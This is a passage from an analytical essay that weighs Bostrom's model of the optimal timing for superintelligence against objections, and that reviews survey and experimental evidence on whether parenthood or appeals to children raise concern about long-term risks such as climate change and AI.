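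His calculations, however, do not distinguish people by age. They start from a single death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which means that about 22% of people die in a ten-year delay, close to the figure for the grandparent in the example. He then works out the best waiting time as

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* is today's death rate and *n* is the death rate after a successful launch. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. With a risk that halves every ten years, as in the example, waiting pays only if the risk starts above about 26%. With a starting risk of 10%, safety work would have to halve it about every three years.

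Bostrom's single death rate overstates the harm of delay. He writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year out of more than 8 billion, so 7 or 8% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. His single rate implies 22% because it fits an average of 40 remaining years, but most people die in old age. With the realistic figure, the average person's chance of reaching the good outcome in the example falls from 90% to about 88%, rather than to 74%. Not delaying is still slightly better than a ten-year delay, and a delay of a year or two gives about the same chance as no delay.

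### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the new medicine would come soon after superintelligence and reach everyone. It counts only whether people reach the good outcome, not the ordinary years they would lose in a catastrophe, perhaps 80 for the child and 15 for the grandparent. It also leaves out catastrophes in which people survive under a dictatorship or the control of AI systems.

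A delay might also fail to make AI safer. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. He says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, but he sums up its possible practical upshot as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the technology exists and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely. Researchers would learn most from extra time at that point because they could study the real system.

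Counting survivors also treats very different deaths as alike. A grandparent who dies in bed during the delay leaves a family behind, but in a catastrophe the family dies too. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk figure can be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that, by the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people now so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years.

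In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations and what most people want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Häggström calls the accelerationist position abhorrent, though at 58 he is about old enough to gain from faster AI development under the example's numbers.

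Bostrom acknowledges these limits. In a note at the top of an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he left the analysis that counts future people for later work that "might never get done". Häggström regards such statements as a way to avoid responsibility for the conclusion. Häggström's point about consent is strong, because the patient takes the gamble in the surgery comparison, whereas a few companies could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

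His point about future generations doesn't help a parent who relies only on concern for her own children. That position is attractive because it needs no theory about people who do not yet exist, but the easiest answer to Bostrom depends on such a theory. Without one, she has to explain why her daughter's extra 5 points should count for more than the 14 that somebody else's grandfather loses.

### Where the positions part

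How much each person gains or loses from a ten-year delay depends on how large the risk from AI is and how much the delay would reduce it. The table keeps the same chances of dying from other causes and changes only the risk from AI. Each cell gives the chance of reaching the good outcome if superintelligence comes now and if it comes in ten years.

| Risk now and after ten years | Child | Grandparent |
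|---|---|---|
| 10%, then 5% | 90%, then 94.8% | 90%, then 76% |
| 10%, then 10% | 90%, then 89.8% | 90%, then 72% |
| 10%, then 0% | 90%, then 99.8% | 90%, then 80% |
| 50%, then 25% | 50%, then 74.9% | 50%, then 60% |
| 1%, then 0.5% | 99%, then 99.3% | 99%, then 79.6% |

If the risk is 50%, a delay that halves it is worth the wait even for the grandparent, so someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky can recommend delay to people of any age, provided that the time makes AI safer. If the risk is 10%, the grandparent loses from a ten-year delay even if it removes the danger completely. The child gains in every case except the one where delay doesn't reduce the risk, but the gain is tiny if the risk is only 1%. Two loving parents can therefore reasonably disagree about slowing AI if one expects safety research to succeed and the other expects a pause to push AI development into secrecy.

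Whose lives count can matter even more. A parent who considers only her young children will usually favour a delay that makes AI safer. Someone who gives equal weight to everybody alive, including the old and the sick, may favour speed at a 10% risk of extinction, so impartiality doesn't always make people more cautious. Counting future generations as well usually favours delay, because waiting ten years would affect them little, whereas extinction would mean they never lived. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for their sake if it makes extinction less likely.

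## What studies show about parenthood, concern for the future and persuasion

Bengio says that thinking about his family changed what he works on, and he now mentions them to influence what other people do. One case can't show how common either effect is, and either could occur without the other. Having children could make people care more about distant dangers even if speeches about children persuade nobody, and such speeches could persuade people without children. Researchers have tested both possibilities on climate change, another danger that may fall hardest on the young.

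### Polls of parents about AI

American parents of children under 18 seem more comfortable with AI than other adults do. In the spring of 2026, YouGov's *Parents of children under 18 are more likely to say parents should let their children use AI tools* (2026) reported on two surveys, each of about 1,100 adult citizens. Among these parents, 44% expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives, compared with 27% of other adults and 31% of all adults. Those percentages imply that roughly a quarter of the respondents, or about 260 people, were parents of children under 18, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. Parents were also more likely to have a great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions, by 12% to 4%.

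These answers don't show whether parents are less afraid of catastrophe. Someone can find AI useful at work and still worry that it will kill her children. The "other adults" also include people whose children have grown up, so Bengio would count as one of them.

Parents sound much less comfortable when pollsters ask about AI's effect on their families. Capita's *Parents Fear AI, But the Risk to Families Is Not Evenly Distributed* (2025) reports that 44% of surveyed American parents with children under 12 expected AI to reduce their family's long-term economic security, while 19% expected it to increase it. Stone (2026), writing for the Institute for Family Studies, reports that about 40% of parents are concerned about AI's effect on their children's careers, and that they worry far more about technology than about climate change. More than half of parents surveyed by Common Sense Media worried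 that AI would make it harder for their children to find jobs. These figures include no comparison with people who don't have children, and they measure concern about work and money rather than catastrophe.

### Why parents and non-parents are hard to compare

A survey showing that most people in AI safety have children wouldn't show that the children drew them to the work, because parents differ from other people in many ways that also affect their opinions. *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (Thomas, Fisher and colleagues, 2017) analysed British data in which people who had a baby during the study were 29 on average, while everyone else averaged 48. The new parents also had higher incomes. Age probably matters for opinions about AI as well, since Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that concern among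 young adults was still rising in June. A poll that finds parents less worried than non-parents may partly reflect how many of the non-parents are in their twenties.

People's view of the future can also affect whether they choose to have children. Kokotajlo told his wife that they should have no more children. If enough people who fear AI decide not to have children, parents will be less afraid than non-parents on average, even if having a child makes everybody more afraid. This selection effect seems small for climate change. Gazmararian's *Valuing the Future* (2024) cites a 2021 poll in which only 5% of childless American adults under 50 said that climate change kept them from having children. The effect could be larger among AI researchers with short timelines.

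A better method is to question the same people before and after some of them have children. Suppose that *A* is the average level of concern among people who become parents and *B* is the average among people who don't. The estimated effect of having a child is then

(*A* after − *A* before) − (*B* after − *B* before).

If concern rises from 50% to 57% among the new parents and from 50% to 53% among the others, the estimated effect of parenthood is 4 percentage points. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes lasting differences such as upbringing, and subtracting the change in the other group removes trends that affect everyone. The estimate can still be wrong if something else changes around the time of the birth, such as getting married or moving to the suburbs.

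### What happens after a birth

The legacy hypothesis is the claim that having children makes people care more and do more about long-term dangers. Most studies that follow people over time give it little support.

Thomas and colleagues followed 18,176 people in Britain between two rounds of a survey about three years apart. In that time 1,656 of them had a baby, 740 for the first time. The researchers compared how three attitudes and eleven habits changed among people who had a baby and among everyone else. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that people with a new baby had become slightly less likely to put on more clothes instead of turning up the heating, to take public transport and to share a car. Each habit fell by 0.11 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Among first-time parents who had already been more concerned than average about the environment, the desire for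 a greener life rose by 0.09 points on a three-point scale, but their habits didn't improve.

Having a baby makes many of the habits in this study harder to keep up. Parents who turn up the heating for a newborn may care about the climate as much as before. The study also didn't measure campaigning or career changes, which are closer to what Bengio did.

Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, asked about beliefs as well as behaviour. They used seven years of answers from 23,027 New Zealanders, who had 1,522 births between them, to test whether each person's answers changed after a birth. None of the six measures changed significantly, although the sample was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations. However, only about 400 of the births were first children. Belief that climate change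 is real rose by 0.09 standard deviations after a first birth, but this rise was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The German study *From parenthood to planet care?* (Zoch and Kapelle, 2025) has more births and a longer follow-up. It covers 12,198 people and 3,746 births, and follows parents for up to ten years after a birth. Zoch and Kapelle compared parents' answers with their own answers from more than two years before the birth. The share who were very concerned about the environment or the climate changed by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Fathers became less concerned about the environment for a few years, while mothers became less concerned about the climate, so it is hard to see a pattern. The survey offered only three answers, which the researchers reduced to two, so they could have missed small changes in concern.

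Gazmararian's study is the exception. It used a panel of 9,500 Americans questioned in 2010, 2012 and 2014, and found that becoming a parent raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points, compared with similar people who had not had a child. The effect began to fade two to four years later. Only 187 people in the panel became parents, so the effect amounts to about eight people changing their minds.

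The American result may differ because the question was about what should be done. New parents could want governments to act on climate change without worrying about it more or having time to do anything themselves. The result could also be due to chance. The German and New Zealand studies include far more births and are good evidence that having a child barely changes how concerned the average person is. It is less clear whether having a child changes support for policy, because one study with 187 new parents is not enough evidence to tell.

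### Becoming a grandparent

Bengio was already a father when he set Russell's argument aside, so becoming a grandfather is a closer comparison than becoming a father. In *For the Future of Our Grandchildren*, Voorintholt, van den Berg and Soetevent (2025) studied 6,216 British parents aged 40 to 79, of whom 562 became grandparents over about six years. The survey asked whether the effects of climate change were too far off to worry about.

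At the start of the study, grandparents were less worried than other parents by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. But they were also ten years older on average and less likely to have a higher qualification, so this gap doesn't show that having grandchildren makes people care less. When the researchers followed the same people over time, becoming a grandparent raised worry by 0.03 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero.

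Among the younger half of the new grandparents, born in 1957 or later, worry did rise by 0.13 points. Bengio became a grandfather at a similar age. This is weak evidence, because the researchers tried several subgroups and a second method did not confirm the difference. That method used the tendency of people whose first child is a girl to become grandparents sooner. Its estimates of the overall effect were negative but too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

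### Whether mentioning children persuades people

Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the risk from asbestos more harshly when asked to imagine being a parent, but having children at home made no apparent difference. A speaker might therefore move an audience by getting them to think about children, even if the parents in the audience are no more worried than anyone else.

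Several experiments on climate change have found effects of this kind. Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, asked some participants to write a short essay about how they wanted future generations to remember them. According to Pacific Standard's *He Was a Fine Man—He Recycled*, 312 Americans took part online and half wrote the essay. Those who wrote it then expressed stronger beliefs about climate change and stronger intentions to act, and gave more of a possible $10 bonus to an environmental charity. The sample was fairly small, and the researchers measured the effects straight after the essay. The task didn't require anyone to think about their own children. People without children can also want to be remembered well, and that motive is different from love.

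The economist Trisha Shrum tested an appeal to family more directly, in an experiment published in 2021. Independent on Saturday's *How writing letters can inspire climate action* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 Americans wrote a letter to a future family member about climate change, an essay about its risks, or an account of their daily routine. Those who wrote about climate change gave 11% more to a tree-planting charity than those who wrote about their routine. Shrum found evidence that writing to a child or grandchild made parents and grandparents more aware of their existing worries about how climate change might affect their children. But the essay also raised donations, so much of the effect may have come from thinking about the risk for a few minutes. Independent replication would be useful because Shrum co-founded a project that uses such letters.

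Writing about climate change led Shrum's participants to give more, but it did not make them think the risk was any greater. Love for his grandson may likewise have moved Bengio to act without changing how great he thought the risk from AI was.

Gazmararian ran two experiments with shorter prompts. In one, half of 2,006 American adults read a sentence asking them to think about their children, or to imagine having some. Their willingness to make sacrifices for the next generation rose by 0.17 standard deviations. In the other, some of the 1,269 parents wrote about their hopes for their children before answering questions. Among those who wrote, willingness to give something up for a later benefit rose by 0.11 standard deviations. Support for climate policy also rose, though more clearly in the first experiment, where the question mentioned the next generation. People who have just been asked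 to think about children may guess what answer the researcher wants.

In a more recent experiment, an appeal to family did not clearly increase parents' support for climate policies or their donations, and it did no better than a letter from a stranger. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, gave American parents one of three texts about life in 2050: a factual report, a letter from an invented stranger, or an AI-written letter in the voice of their own child. Both letters increased empathy for future generations. However, support for a package of climate policies was 0.05 points lower after the child's letter than after the report (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14), and the share of parents who donated was 4 percentage points higher (interval −2 to 10).

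Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the researchers analysed only the 1,654 who opened both of the futures they were offered. This left 659 people in the report group and 480 in the child's-letter group, so the parents who remained in the letter group may have been unusual. A computer-generated letter written as if by the reader's daughter may also put people off in a way that a real grandfather would not.

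Shrum, whose result was different, had participants write something themselves, while Powdthavee's participants read what somebody else had prepared. Powdthavee and colleagues note that in a study across 63 countries, letters to future generations were among the most successful ways to raise support for climate policy. People may be more easily moved by working out for themselves what a danger means for a child they love than by hearing about it.

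### How far the climate results apply to AI

Climate change will do much of its damage decades from now. A childless woman of 50 may not expect to see the worst of it, and having a child would give her a stake in those later decades. If AI could kill everyone within ten years, she has a stake whether or not she has a child. Gazmararian attributes part of the rise in support for climate policy to parents looking further ahead, but looking further ahead can't add much concern about a danger so close. It could matter more to someone who expects dangerous AI late in the century. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), for instance, place AI among the threats that will probably harm future generations most.

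New parents might also respond more strongly to a danger they expect soon than to climate change. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the immediate needs of a baby crowd out concern for the environment. Gazmararian argues that cautious people tend to oppose climate policy because its costs come now and its benefits later. Cautious parents who believed that AI might kill their child before she finished school would have reason to support acting now. This is a guess, but it fits Bengio's account, in which his family began to affect his work after he came to expect advanced AI sooner.

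An average close to zero can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose one new parent in 200 became so worried that they changed career. The German study would contain about 19 of them, and they would raise the share of very concerned parents by at most half a percentage point, too little to notice. So the surveys are compatible with Bengio's story, but they give no reason to expect many other researchers to react as he did when they have children or grandchildren.

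The experiments on persuasion mostly measured opinions and small donations within minutes of the prompt. Leaving a job is a much bigger sacrifice than a small donation, and a feeling that lasts an afternoon won't keep anyone working on AI safety for years. Bengio's Security Council speech resembles the letters that parents read in Powdthavee's study, since the diplomats only had to listen. His open letter is closer to the writing tasks because it asks researchers to examine their own reasons for staying. It might also work, as Shrum's letters did, without changing their view of the risk, because many already think the danger is real.
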